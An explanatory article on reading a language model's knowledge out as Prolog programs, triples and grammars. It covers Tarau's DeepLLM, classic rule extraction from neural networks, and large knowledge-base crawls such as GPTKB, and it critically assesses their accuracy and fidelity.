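# Extracting Logic Programs from a Language Model to Inspect What It Knows

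## What does it mean to read a model's knowledge out as a logic program?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In training, it picks up a great deal of information about the world, such as which city is the capital of France or what tends to happen when a driver brakes late. The information a model can draw on without documents or a search engine is usually called its *parametric memory*. It is spread over the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can look up a fact by reading them directly. One proposal for inspecting this information is to question the model systematically and write its answers in a formal language that people can read and programs can check. Tarau (2025), in *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods*, does this with several kinds of logic program. The result is an *elicited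 program*, a set of rules, triples or grammar productions obtained by querying a model.

Asking a model what it knows in a chat, the obvious alternative to extracting a logic program, gives a poor inventory of its knowledge, because the answer covers only what the question brought up and doesn't show what it leaves out. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT, an early language model from Google that fills in blanks in sentences. When the prompt was "DirectX is developed by" followed by a blank, BERT's top guess was Intel. When the blank came at the front of a sentence about who released DirectX, its top guess was Microsoft, which is correct. Across 41 relations, searching for better prompts and pooling their answers raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6% without changing the model. Any single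 prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model could produce.

BERT is far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, so we shouldn't assume those percentages hold for them. But the underlying difficulty applies to language models in general. A database query either matches a record or fails, whereas a language model returns its most probable words whether or not it has stored the fact. A wrong answer can mean that the weights lack the fact or that the question was badly posed, and one reply isn't enough to tell which.

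### A small logic program

A logic program is a list of statements from which a computer can draw conclusions. Gheorghiu (2025), in *On the Logical Content of Logic Programs*, illustrates the idea with a family, in the notation of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language:

```
parent(alice, bob).
parent(alice, carol).
parent(bob, dave).
parent(carol, eve).

grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
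```

An *atom* is the name of a property or relation applied to particular things, as in `parent(alice, bob)`. An atom on its own line is a *fact*, which is true without conditions. The last line is a *rule*. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and capital letters stand for anyone, so the rule means that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The part before `:-` is the rule's *head*, and the conditions after it are its *body*.

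Facts and rules of this shape are both *Horn clauses*. A Horn clause is a rule with at most one conclusion: if all its conditions hold, the conclusion holds. "At most one" leaves room for a clause with no conclusion, which works as a prohibition. The line `false :- parent(X, X)` forbids anyone from being their own parent. (Dual Horn clauses turn the shape around, with at most one condition and any number of alternative conclusions.)

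A *query* asks what follows from the program. The query `?- grandparent(alice, X)` returns Dave and Eve, although no line of the program links Alice to either of them. To get everything that follows, and not only the answer to one query, a computer starts from an empty set and works forward in rounds:

| Round | What enters the set | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the four `parent` facts | they have no conditions to meet |
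| 2 | `grandparent(alice, dave)` | Alice is a parent of Bob, and Bob of Dave |
| 2 | `grandparent(alice, eve)` | Alice is a parent of Carol, and Carol of Eve |
| 3 | nothing | no rule yields anything new, so the process stops |

The resulting six atoms are the program's *minimal model*, the smallest set of statements that makes every clause true. Every clause would still hold if `grandparent(bob, alice)` were added, but the minimal model excludes it because it doesn't follow from the program.

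Mathematically, the procedure applies a function *T_P* repeatedly, starting from the empty set. For a program *P* and a set of atoms *I*, *T_P*(*I*) is the set of heads of all clauses whose bodies lie entirely inside *I*, once names have replaced the variables. The first application gives the four facts, the second gives all six atoms, and the third gives the same six. A set that *T_P* returns unchanged is a fixpoint. For programs without negation, the least fixpoint is the minimal model, which contains exactly the atoms that follow from the program by ordinary logic (Sergot, 2005, *Minimal models and fixpoint semantics for definite logic programs*). The last step is to check the prohibitions. If the set contains all the conditions of a `false` clause, the program contradicts itself and has no model.

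Working forward has a practical advantage for elicited programs. A model's answers are often circular, with one claim supporting a second, which supports the first. Prolog's usual search works backward from the query and can loop forever on such claims, so Tarau computes minimal models in rounds.

Two other formats are also logic programs, written in a different notation. A *triple* is a fact written as subject, relation, object. The triple (Alice, parent, Bob) carries the same information as `parent(alice, bob)`, so a knowledge base of triples is a logic program with two-place facts and no rules.

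Grammars take one more step. In a *definite clause grammar* the production `sentence --> noun_phrase, verb_phrase` is shorthand for this clause:

```
sentence(S0, S) :- noun_phrase(S0, S1), verb_phrase(S1, S).
```

The extra arguments are lists of words. S0 is the starting list. Taking a noun phrase off the front of S0 leaves S1, and taking a verb phrase off the front of S1 leaves S. If the vocabulary has "dogs" as a noun phrase and "bark" as a verb phrase, the query `sentence([dogs, bark], [])` succeeds because no words remain at the end. The same clauses can both recognise and generate sentences.

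Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, say that the general purpose of turning a network's knowledge into symbols is inspection, so that the designer can work out how the system behaves. When the claims are written as clauses, an inspector can print them all or search for every one that mentions a given medicine. The inspector can also add a prohibition by hand to find claims that conflict with it, or trace a conclusion back to the facts and rules that support it. For example, `grandparent(alice, eve)` rests on two facts and one rule, and if one of those facts, `parent(carol, eve)`, proves false, the conclusion loses its support. Doing any of this with a page of chat prose would first take a good deal of interpretation.

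Tarau points out, however, that the items a language model generates may be related only by similar meaning, with no logical connection between them. For that reason, his software makes it optional to discard a program that contradicts itself. Where items are linked only by similarity, `:-` no longer means "if", and an inspector who traces a conclusion back is following a chain of associations.

### Reading rules out of networks before language models

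The idea of extracting rules from a neural network is older than language models. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Research then slowed, possibly because interest in neural networks had faded, and has picked up again with the recent demand for interpretable systems. The early networks were mostly small classifiers that took a fixed set of inputs, such as a patient's test results, and returned a category.

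A taxonomy that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in 1995 divides the methods by how far they look inside. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and describe only how its outputs depend on its inputs. *Decompositional* methods read the weights, write rules for each unit and then join these up. (The taxonomy also has a class for hybrids.)

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, a black-box method that builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a category. It uses the network as an *oracle*, the source of answers to the extractor's queries. An ordinary tree-building algorithm runs short of training examples as the branches divide. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that fit a given branch and having the network classify them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing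 each test. To decide where to grow the tree next, it multiplies the share of cases that reach a node by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. It therefore expands the nodes that account for the most disagreement first.

Craven and Shavlik measured each tree's accuracy, the percentage of test cases it classified correctly, and its fidelity, the percentage on which it agreed with the network. On heart-disease data, the tree was 81.8% accurate and agreed with its network on 94.1% of cases. Agreement was lower for recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The network was 90.6% accurate and the tree 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7% of cases. Because promoter recognition is a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. They disagreed on 14.3% of cases and the network was three points more accurate, so the tree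 was right and the network wrong in nearly 6% of cases. Those cases raise the tree's accuracy, but they are errors for someone who wants to know what the network would do.

Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* illustrates the weight-reading approach with a unit named Z that has seven incoming links. The links from inputs A, C and F have weights close to 6, and the other four have weights close to 1. The method replaces each weight with its group's average, 6.1 or 1.1. Z switches on when the incoming total exceeds 10.9. Any two heavy links total 12.2, which is enough, while one heavy link and all four light ones total only 10.5. The light links therefore never affect whether Z switches on, so the method drops them and the unit becomes a rule: if at least two of A, C and F are true, then Z.

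This depends on assumptions that fail for networks that start from a random configuration, as language models do. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from hand-written rules, so every unit had a name before training, and they assumed that training would not shift its meaning much. They also assumed that each unit is either fully on or fully off. Even in this favourable setting, Towell and Shavlik (1993) warn in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that extracted rules can both miss cases that the network accepts and accept cases that it rejects, generally because many small weights that the rules leave out add up. They saw no way to limit what kinds of difference would appear, short of copying the network outright.

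An extractor can query a language model about any relation that words can express, whereas a classifier has a fixed set of outputs. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed treating a language model like a database. They took triples from existing collections, turned each into a sentence with the object missing, and checked whether the model ranked the right word first. By their definition, a model knows (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can complete "Dante was born in" with "Florence".

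On some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, the larger BERT model's first guess was right 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that extracts relations from text got 33.8%, although Petroni and colleagues had given it sentences known to express the facts and generous help in matching names. The comparison was a surprise at the time and set off a line of research. BERT did well on relations that pair items one to one, such as countries and capitals (74.5%), and poorly where each subject can have several objects (24.3%). But always guessing the most frequent object for each relation, whatever the subject, would have scored 22.0%, about two thirds of BERT's total. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences that contained them.

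Their test also starts from facts that the researchers already have, so it cannot turn up a claim that nobody thought to check. Tarau's approach instead has the model supply both the claims and the rules, given only a topic. This removes a safeguard that TREPAN had. TREPAN fitted its tree to thousands of the network's own decisions, so the tree was bound to agree with the network to some extent. A rule that a language model writes on request is just more generated text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the model's answers to other questions.

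### Three meanings of "the model knows P"

For a logic program the word "know" has a fairly clean meaning. The program knows an atom if the atom follows from its clauses. For a language model, people use the same word for at least three different things, where P is any statement:

- The model asserts P when asked.
- The model answers other questions as if P were true.
- The model's internal states encode P, and the model uses that encoding to produce its answers.

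Petroni and colleagues tested for assertion and also required the assertion to be correct. It can be hard to tell which answer a model asserts. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT gave Rome and Florence practically the same probability and listed Rome first, though the correct answer was Florence. Assertion also doesn't guarantee the rest. A model might recite the rule for how a knight moves in chess and then propose an illegal knight move. And a model could answer every question as if P were true because it had learned each answer separately, without any encoding of P that all the answers depend on.

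An assertion's presence in the program shows only that the model made it. The program itself can be evaluated in three ways. *Accuracy* is how well it agrees with the world. *Behavioural fidelity* is how well it agrees with the model's answers to questions that weren't used to build it. The questions must be new because a program will match the answers it was copied from almost by construction. *Internal fidelity* is how well it agrees with what the network encodes and uses. Questioning the model cannot measure this directly, so researchers have to examine the network's internal activity, and preferably change it to see whether the answers change.

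An invented case shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a model has picked up the idea that whales are fish, and an extractor obtains this program from it:

```
fish(whale).
has_gills(X) :- fish(X).
```

The minimal model contains `has_gills(whale)`. When asked in separate, fresh conversations, the language model answers that whales breathe through gills and that a whale would belong in a book about fish. The program is therefore inaccurate about whales but has high behavioural fidelity, since it matches the language model's answers. That makes it useful to an inspector looking for false beliefs. If the extractor had checked each claim against an encyclopedia and replaced the first line with `mammal(whale)`, the program would have become more accurate but a worse record of the language model.

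Internal fidelity remains open in this case. The network may encode something like "whales are fish" and derive the answer about gills from it, as the program does. Or "whale" may have appeared near both "gills" and "fish" in the training text, and the network may have learned each answer separately. Both networks would give the same replies and yield the same two lines of Prolog, but correcting the belief about fish would also correct the answer about gills only in the network that derives one from the other.

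## How does recursive prompting turn a model's answers into Horn clauses?

Tarau's system, DeepLLM, starts from a short phrase and questions a language model about it repeatedly, building each new question from the previous answers. *Full Automation of Goal-driven LLM Dialog Threads with And-Or Recursors* (Tarau, 2023) describes the method, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tarau adapted it from an interpreter for Horn clauses. An ordinary interpreter searches a stored program for a clause whose head matches the current goal, whereas DeepLLM has the language model supply the material for a new clause when it reaches the goal.

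The language model returns short lists of phrases, and ordinary Python code adds the `:-` signs and the commas. Tarau divided the work this way because he found that language models handle natural language better than formal notation. He kept to Horn clauses because the models handled negation badly. Each rule in the finished program is therefore the model's answer to a question, put into logical form by the software, and not a rule the model itself stated.

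### From a phrase to a program

The starting phrase is the *initiator goal*. Two kinds of prompt then alternate. The OR prompt requests alternative ways to reach or explain the current goal. If the goal is `h`, each answer gets its own clause, and any one of them is enough to establish `h`:

```
h :- a1.
h :- a2.
```

The AND prompt then takes each alternative and requests a list of items that belong under it. The software puts the whole list into the body of one clause, which applies only if every item holds:

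```
a1 :- b1, b2, b3.
```

Each item in the body becomes a new goal, and the cycle starts again. In a short run on "Logic programming", the OR prompt produced three alternatives: symbolic reasoning, rule-based systems and predicate calculus. The AND prompt produced five items for each. Two of the resulting clauses are:

```
'Logic Programming' :- 'Predicate calculus'.
'Predicate calculus' :- 'Quantifier elimination', 'First-order logic',
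    'Skolemization process', 'Resolution principle', 'Herbrand universe'.
```

Each phrase in quotation marks is a single atom with no variables. "First-order logic" and "First-order logic inference" both occur in this run, but the words they share do not link them in the program.

Every prompt also includes a running context, which lists the goals already opened on the current branch. The model keeps no memory between calls, so without the context its answers could drift off topic. For example, "Lack of diversity" means different things under "Biased AI" and "Failing ecosystems". But the software leaves the context out of the clauses, so a list that the model gave for one branch becomes a general rule that applies wherever the same phrase appears.

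The recursion doesn't stop on its own, so the user sets a depth limit. Phrases at the limit stay unexplored and become *abducibles*, statements taken as true unless something rules them out. The run on logic programming stopped after one OR step and one AND step, and its 15 unexplored phrases were added to the program as facts.

The prompts largely determine how big the program gets, so a long program is not evidence that the model knows a lot about the topic. For causal questions, Tarau prompts the model for two or three alternatives and then three to five items for each, so every level multiplies the number of open goals by 6 to 15. Three levels give 216 to 3,375 unexplored phrases.

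### Causes become conditions

The OR prompt for causes reads "Generate 2-3 alternative explanations citing facts that might cause" the goal, and the AND prompt reads "Generate 3-5 explanations of 2-4 words each for the causes of" the goal. Both prompts elicit causes, but the program treats answers to the OR prompt as separate routes to the goal and answers to the AND prompt as conditions that must all hold together. The program adds this last requirement itself, because the AND prompt doesn't specify that the causes have to work in combination.

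Suppose the goal is a house fire and the model answers the AND prompt with faulty wiring, unattended cooking and cigarettes. These are sensible answers, and any one of them can start a fire. The software would write:

```
house_fire :- faulty_wiring, unattended_cooking, cigarettes.
```

This clause implies a fire only when all three causes are present. Three separate clauses, the form the software reserves for OR answers, would be a closer translation. They would still be too strong, because they would turn "might cause" into "if this, then that", and most unattended pans don't start house fires.

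In Tarau's run on "Biased AI", one branch similarly leads from a lack of incentives for companies to share data to "Privacy concerns". Since OR and AND steps alternate, "Privacy concerns" must come from an AND list, so the rule requires it together with the other items on that list. Yet privacy concerns alone could discourage a company from sharing data.

The AND form suits instructions much better. For "Repair a flat tire", the model offered three real alternatives: fitting the spare, patching the puncture, or inflating the tire and checking for leaks. The list under fitting the spare has ten steps, from parking on a flat surface to putting the tools away, and nearly all of them are needed. An inspector can also spot a missing step by reading the eight short items under patching the puncture, which end with reattaching the tire to the vehicle but never include taking it off.

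For scientific topics, the AND prompt requests phrases that occur as keyphrases only in papers about the goal. "Herbrand universe" is a reasonable answer under "Predicate calculus", but it can't serve as a condition because it names a concept, which can't be true or false. Tarau acknowledges that the mapping to logic suits some tasks better than others.

### What the minimal model leaves out

Once the program is complete, DeepLLM computes its minimal model. For "Logic programming", the model's atoms are all 19 phrases in the program: the initiator, its three alternatives and the 15 items below them.

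The minimal model contains everything that the language model generated, as long as every branch reaches the depth limit and nothing removes a phrase there. Every phrase at the limit is a fact. Each phrase one level up has a clause whose body consists of such facts, so it enters the minimal model in the next round, and the same happens at every level up to the initiator. The minimal model would contain the same 19 phrases if the software had mistakenly written every AND list as separate clauses, so computing it cannot reveal that mistake.

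The grandparent program did better because its rule had variables, which let the computer derive atoms that nobody had typed in. The program here has no variables, so inference can only select from the phrases it already contains, and it rejects none of them when every unexplored phrase counts as true.

For the inference to make any difference, something has to reject some of the phrases. DeepLLM can use a second instance of the language model as an oracle for this. The oracle's prompt has it decide whether a phrase is "relevant for our interest in" the initiator goal and answer True or False. "True" therefore means that the phrase is on topic, but the program goes on to treat the phrase as a true statement. In the run on biased AI, the oracle accepted "Lack of diverse data" and turned down "Intellectual Property" and "Incomplete data". An oracle that judges only relevance has no reason to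 reject a claim that is on topic and wrong. (It also only filters phrases that the model has already produced, whereas some learning algorithms build the rules themselves from yes-or-no answers.)

A rating oracle gives a score from 0 to 100, which the software converts into a probability and compares with a threshold. DeepLLM can also check phrases against trusted documents. It represents each text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is close to those of texts with similar meanings, and measures how close a phrase is to the nearest trusted sentences. In a run on the expansion of the universe that used facts from Wikipedia, "Accelerating universe" scored 0.73 and passed, while "Energy density" scored 0.358 and failed. Tarau set the threshold for a run on artificial general intelligence at 0.35, low enough for a score of 0.358 to pass. Checking against Wikipedia may well make a program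 more accurate, but the program no longer comes from parametric memory alone.

The difference between AND and OR matters once a filter rejects an item. Suppose a filter rejects "Semantic networks" in the run on logic programming. "Symbolic reasoning" has only one clause, which requires "Semantic networks" and four other items, so it can no longer be derived, even though the other four items remain in the model. "Logic Programming" can still be derived through its two remaining alternatives, and the minimal model shrinks from 19 atoms to 17. If the five items were independent examples of symbolic reasoning, losing one shouldn't have affected it.

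A rejected phrase can still end up in the model. When a phrase is too far from the trusted facts, the software gives it a clause with the body `fail`. That clause can never prove the phrase, but another clause still can. Something similar may explain a result in a film recommendation run that started from *The Godfather*. The True/False oracle rejected *Reservoir Dogs* three times, yet the film is in the final minimal model of 11 titles. Tarau printed only parts of the run, and they don't include a clause that would show whether this happened.

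Prohibitions rule out a combination, but Tarau reports that enforcing them strictly often leaves the program with no model. His software can instead accept a partial model that supports the initiator.

He also warns of "butterfly effects" at greater depth, where a small change in a prompt's wording can drastically change the resulting model. This is a serious problem for using the program as a record of what the language model knows, because the language model's weights are the same under both wordings. Rerunning the software with the same prompts won't reveal the instability, because DeepLLM stores every answer and reuses it when the same question comes up. The second run therefore reproduces the program exactly, whether or not the language model would have answered the same way again.

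### Arguing backward from consequences

DeepLLM can also start with a hypothesis and explore what would follow from it. For this, Tarau (2024), in *Through the Looking Glass, and what Horn Clause Programs Found There*, uses dual Horn clauses. The clause `p => q ; r` means that if *p* is true, at least one of *q* and *r* is true. If both turn out false, *p* must be false as well:

(*p* → *q* ∨ *r*) ∧ ¬*q* ∧ ¬*r* → ¬*p*

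Refuting *p* therefore means refuting every consequence on its list, just as proving the head of a Horn clause means proving every condition in its body. So Tarau can translate `p => q ; r` into the ordinary clause `p :- q, r` and store it in a separate module named `false`. When a query succeeds in that module, the program has refuted the statement.

One of his examples, which he edited from a language model's answer, refutes the claim that negative gravity fields are possible. The listed consequences of the claim include planets and stars dispersing and relativity theory being incorrect. The program marks these `=> false`, meaning they are untrue, so the claim is refuted by ordinary logic.

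The same sign has a different meaning in the example that Tarau published in 2025, which begins with tailgating. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```
'tailgate when driving' => 'Increased accident risk' ; 'Reduced reaction time'.
'Increased accident risk' => 'Legal consequences' ; 'Severe injury likelihood' ; ... .
'Legal consequences' => false.
'Severe injury likelihood' => false.
```

In this program, Tarau uses `=> false` to mark "things that we do not want to happen". The query `?- false:'tailgate when driving'` succeeds, which he intends as advice to a driver, or to a driving program, to avoid tailgating. Read as logic, the program would instead mean that legal consequences and severe injuries don't occur, and therefore that nobody tailgates.

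The advice is good, but the logic doesn't support it once "unwanted" has replaced "untrue". An operation may lead to pain or a scar, both unwanted, and still be worth having. The method cannot weigh harms against benefits. Editing the list can also produce strange results. Suppose an inspector decides that higher insurance premiums, another consequence of increased accident risk, are tolerable and removes their "unwanted" mark. The program can then no longer refute "Increased accident risk", because refutation requires every consequence on the list to be marked. The query about tailgating fails, even though severe injury is still unwanted.

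The procedure's design also determines the result in advance. DeepLLM prompts the model for negative consequences and marks every unexplored one `=> false`. The marks then spread back to the starting phrase by the same steps that filled the minimal model earlier. If the user had entered "wear a seat belt" and the model had listed bruising and discomfort, the program would have produced advice against seat belts. An inspector can use the clauses to see which harms the model associates with a topic, but the successful query adds nothing to that list.

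A longer program about escalation after the use of tactical nuclear weapons joins some consequences with commas, which mean "and", where a dual Horn clause should have semicolons, which mean "or". If global nuclear war leads to fallout *and* economic collapse, showing that one of them won't happen is enough to refute the war, but with *or*, both have to be refuted. Someone inspecting the program can't tell whether the difference reflects anything in the model.

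### Computing the fixpoint with a matrix

At greater depths, Tarau says, the generated programs can quickly reach millions of clauses. He therefore also wrote a version of the fixpoint computation that uses matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast. An invented program with four atoms shows how it works:

```
s.
r :- s.
p :- q, r.
```

The matrix has a row for each atom as a head and a column for each atom as a condition. For a clause with *n* conditions, the head's row has 1/*n* in each condition's column. The fact `s` has a 1 in its own column so that it stays true.

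| Head | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p** | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| **q** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **r** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **s** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A list of zeros and ones records which of the atoms p, q, r and s are true so far, in that order. At the start only `s` is true, so the list is (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the matrix by this list adds up, for each head, the entries of the conditions that are already true. The code then sets every total of at least 1 to 1 and the rest to 0. In the first round `r` reaches 1, which gives (0, 0, 1, 1). In the second round `p` gets ½ from `r` and nothing from `q`, so it stays 0. The list no longer changes, so the minimal model is {r, s}.

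Now add a second clause for `p`:

```
p :- q, s.
```

If we add the second clause's entries to the existing row, the row for `p` becomes (0, 1, ½, ½). Since `r` and `s` are true, each contributes ½ from a different clause, so `p` reaches a total of 1 and enters the model. But both clauses require `q`, which isn't true.

*Partial Evaluation of Logic Programs in Vector Spaces* (2018) avoids this by defining the matrix only for programs in which no two rules share a head. For other programs, Nguyen, Inoue and Sakama (2020), in *Enhancing Linear Algebraic Computation of Logic Programs Using Sparse Representation*, first give each rule body its own new atom. In the example, `p1 :- q, r` and `p2 :- q, s` replace the two clauses, and `p` follows if either `p1` or `p2` does. Both new atoms reach only ½, so `p` is correctly not derived. *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024)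 uses two matrices, one for the bodies and one that connects each body to its head.

DeepLLM's OR step routinely produces clauses that share a head. This is harmless because each clause has only one condition, with a weight of 1, so any true alternative is enough to make the head true, as OR requires. But an error can arise when the same phrase appears on two branches and the model gives it two different AND lists. The multiplication and threshold steps can't detect this error, so the software has to separate the lists when it builds the matrix.

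Speed also remains a problem. Tarau says the running time grows with the cube of the matrix size, and his program handles a few thousand clauses. With a million atoms, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, nearly all of them zero. He plans to use sparse matrices, which store only the nonzero entries.

### Matching by similarity

Prolog matches a query to a fact by *unification*, which requires the two to be identical after values are substituted for their variables. Phrases from a language model seldom repeat word for word, so Tarau's Softlog program uses *soft unification* instead. It computes an embedding of the query, looks up the nearest stored sentences and accepts those within a set distance. In a small test on a file of quotations, the query "What happens if you do not know where you go", with a maximum distance of 0.70, returned a remark by Yogi Berra at 0.59 and one by Lewis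 Carroll at 0.67. Softlog can also save each match as a new clause, with the query as the head and the sentence as the body. An ordinary logic program can then reproduce the answers, but the `:-` in such a clause means only that the two texts were close, and statements about the same subject can be close even when they contradict each other.

### What the experiments measured

Tarau's three papers demonstrate the system through code and sample runs but don't measure the programs' accuracy or behavioural fidelity. The 2023 paper describes the answers as "hallucination-free" and more accurate than those from long sessions with a search engine or chatbot, but gives no figures to support this. It proposes comparing two language models by running both on the same goal to the same depth, then calculating what share of the phrases in the two minimal models appears in both. The same calculation could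 measure the butterfly effects by comparing two runs of one language model with slightly different prompts.

*Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs*, a 2025 workshop paper by Dávila Quintero, compares a trained network to a compiled program, and extraction to decompiling, which recovers readable source code from machine code. In its main example, though, the rules come from cases in the prompt rather than from the network's memory. Dávila Quintero gave Claude Sonnet 4 four cases, each with an author, thread, length, location and action, and asked for rules for when to read and when to skip. The action was "skip" for both long items and "read" for both short ones. Claude answered that length decides the action, and that the rule is to skip long items and read short ones.

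The rules are correct for the table, and the table was in the prompt. A simple check would be to swap "read" and "skip" in the four cases; if the rules swapped too, they would clearly depend on the prompt. Training did contribute to the explanation, in which Claude described the rules as a strategy for managing emails, although the word "emails" doesn't appear in the prompt.

A second experiment used DeepSeek V3 and an Australian tax law already written as rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run. The prompt again contained the rules, and the model had to invent scenarios for testing them and then restate those scenarios in the required sentence patterns. It produced six, including one about a cryptocurrency collector. Dávila Quintero found them useful but incomplete, and had to make some adjustments before they would run.

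The method aims for less than the comparison with decompiling suggests. A decompiler should recover source code that does the same thing as the compiled program, whereas Dávila Quintero wants logic that is correct in its own right, whatever the network's particular inputs and outputs. He leaves methods for evaluating its accuracy to future work. He also warns against taking logical output at face value. He trained a tiny model on three strings of characters that look like Prolog proofs, and it gave a correct next character in five of nine tests. In one of them it continued a string with `d`, as if it had applied the rule `d :- a, b`, but it had only continued a familiar string.

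### Expert systems built from a model's answers

An *expert system* is a program that answers questions in a specialist field from stored facts and rules. Writing down the experts' knowledge has always been the slow part of building one. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025) had language models supply this knowledge and, unlike Tarau, checked how much of it was true.

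Their system starts from a topic and keeps a queue of concepts to explore. For each concept, it sends one prompt requesting a limited number of related concepts and the relations between them. It turns the answer into Prolog facts such as `concept(c)`, `related_to(c, d)` or `written_by(c, d)`, and saves the model's explanations as comments. New concepts join the queue until the system reaches its depth limit. The system has no counterpart to the AND and OR prompts, because the expansion adds only facts. Even `implies(a, b)` is stored as a fact, so Prolog can't derive `b` from `a` unless somebody adds a rule for using such facts.

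Keeping to facts avoids the problem of joint causes and makes each line easier to check. Garrido-Merchán and Puente chose 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy, including Plato, Franz Kafka and World War I. For each topic, they generated a file of nearly 300 lines, drew 10 at random and compared them with encyclopedias and academic sources. Of the 250 lines from Claude Sonnet 3.7, 99.2% were correct. The two errors were a badly formed year in an entry on Thomas Aquinas and a relation that referred to itself. GPT-4.1 made one error (99.6% correct).

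The scores are high, but the test was easy. The topics are among the most written-about in the humanities. The software also adds a `concept` line and a `related_to` line for every concept it finds, and a statement like "the allegory of the cave is a concept" is hard to get wrong. Garrido-Merchán and Puente don't report how many of the 250 lines were of this kind. The scores also don't measure what the model knew but left out.

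They calculate with 95% confidence that Claude's true accuracy was at least 90.6%, if the sampled lines were independent. This follows from their data, though ten lines from one file about Plato may not be fully independent. They also argue that their theory requires a sample of about 258, close to the 250 they used, but they made an arithmetic error. Their formula, 200 × ln(400,000), is about 200 × 12.9, or roughly 2,580.

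An automatic comparison with Wikidata looked much worse at first. Garrido-Merchán and Puente took 76 facts with checkable relations from GPT-4.1's files on Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and World War II, and only 36 (47.4%) matched. Another 26 seemed to conflict with Wikidata, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that 24 were correct. The software had often linked a name to the wrong entry, such as the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. With those 24 counted as correct, the score rises to 60 out of 62 (96.8%), excluding the 14 facts that the comparison couldn't settle. Including them, 60 of 76 facts (79%) have support, and most of the rest are unverified rather than known to be false. All nine claims about who influenced whom failed to match, which Garrido-Merchán and Puente attributed to gaps in Wikidata.

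They also generated files on 25 further topics with GPT-4.1, loaded them into Prolog and ran one simple query on each. Every query worked, which shows that the syntax was valid. With up to 30 related concepts per prompt, they estimate that one level of expansion gives about 900 facts in two minutes for $0.35, two levels give about 25,000 in an hour for $10.50, and three would give 750,000 in 30 hours for $325.

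These checks all concern accuracy or syntax. To test behavioural fidelity, the researchers could have asked the model in a fresh conversation whether each extracted fact was true or false. Their theory describes the model as an oracle that gives every possible fact a probability of being true, but they requested all the relations for a concept at once instead of querying each fact separately.

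## How are a model's facts collected as triples, and how good are they?

Garrido-Merchán and Puente's software ran a small *crawl*, keeping a queue of concepts and expanding each in turn. The term comes from search engines, which find web pages by following links from pages they already have. A crawler for a language model queries the model about one subject, picks out the names in the answer and then queries it about those. Researchers have run such crawls for weeks and collected about 100 million triples from a single model.

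A crawl needs only a starting name, the *seed*. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, built an early crawler, LMCRAWL, and ran it on GPT-3. For a seed such as Alan Turing, LMCRAWL prompted GPT-3 for relations that apply to him, including "educated at" and "place of birth". It then prompted separately for each relation's objects, such as King's College and Sherborne School. GPT-3 also supplied alternative wordings for each name and relation. LMCRAWL tried them all and kept an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it. The objects became new subjects, and the crawl stopped two steps from the seed.

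On 100 test seeds, 82.0% of the triples from two-step crawls were correct, compared with 43.4% for a version without the safeguards. One safeguard was to let GPT-3 answer "Don't know". Cohen and colleagues did this by adding questions that GPT-3 had got wrong to the prompt as examples, with "Don't know" as the answer. This raises accuracy but can lower behavioural fidelity, since GPT-3 might still make the suppressed errors in ordinary conversation.

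LMCRAWL's crawls were small, averaging about 70 facts each on the 20 seeds that Cohen and colleagues used for development. Extending the crawls would have taken many more paid calls to GPT-3, and each wrong object could have led to more wrong triples in the next step.

### From one name to 100 million triples

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, made large crawls affordable by using a single prompt to get all the triples about a subject. They called the result GPTKB and built it from GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The crawl works like this:

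1. The software sends the seed's name and requests every fact that the model knows about it, as triples. The seed was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945. One of the triples was (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
2. Another prompt has the model sort the objects into *named entities*, which are particular people, places, organisations or works, and everything else, such as dates and descriptive phrases.
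3. Each new named entity joins a queue and becomes the subject of its own prompt. The crawl is breadth-first, so the software finishes all the entities one step from Bush before it starts on those two steps away. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.
4. After ten layers, the software stops and merges relation and class names that seem to mean the same thing.

The software sent 5.8 million names to GPT-4o-mini, which returned an empty list for half of them. The other half produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. The crawl took 27 hours, and Hu and colleagues spent $3,500, including trial runs. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on GPT-4.1, a stronger model. That crawl took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities.

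The choice of seed seems to matter little, because most well-known subjects are only a few steps apart. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tried ten seeds, from King Hammurabi to a minor goddess, in small crawls about ancient Babylon and got similar results.

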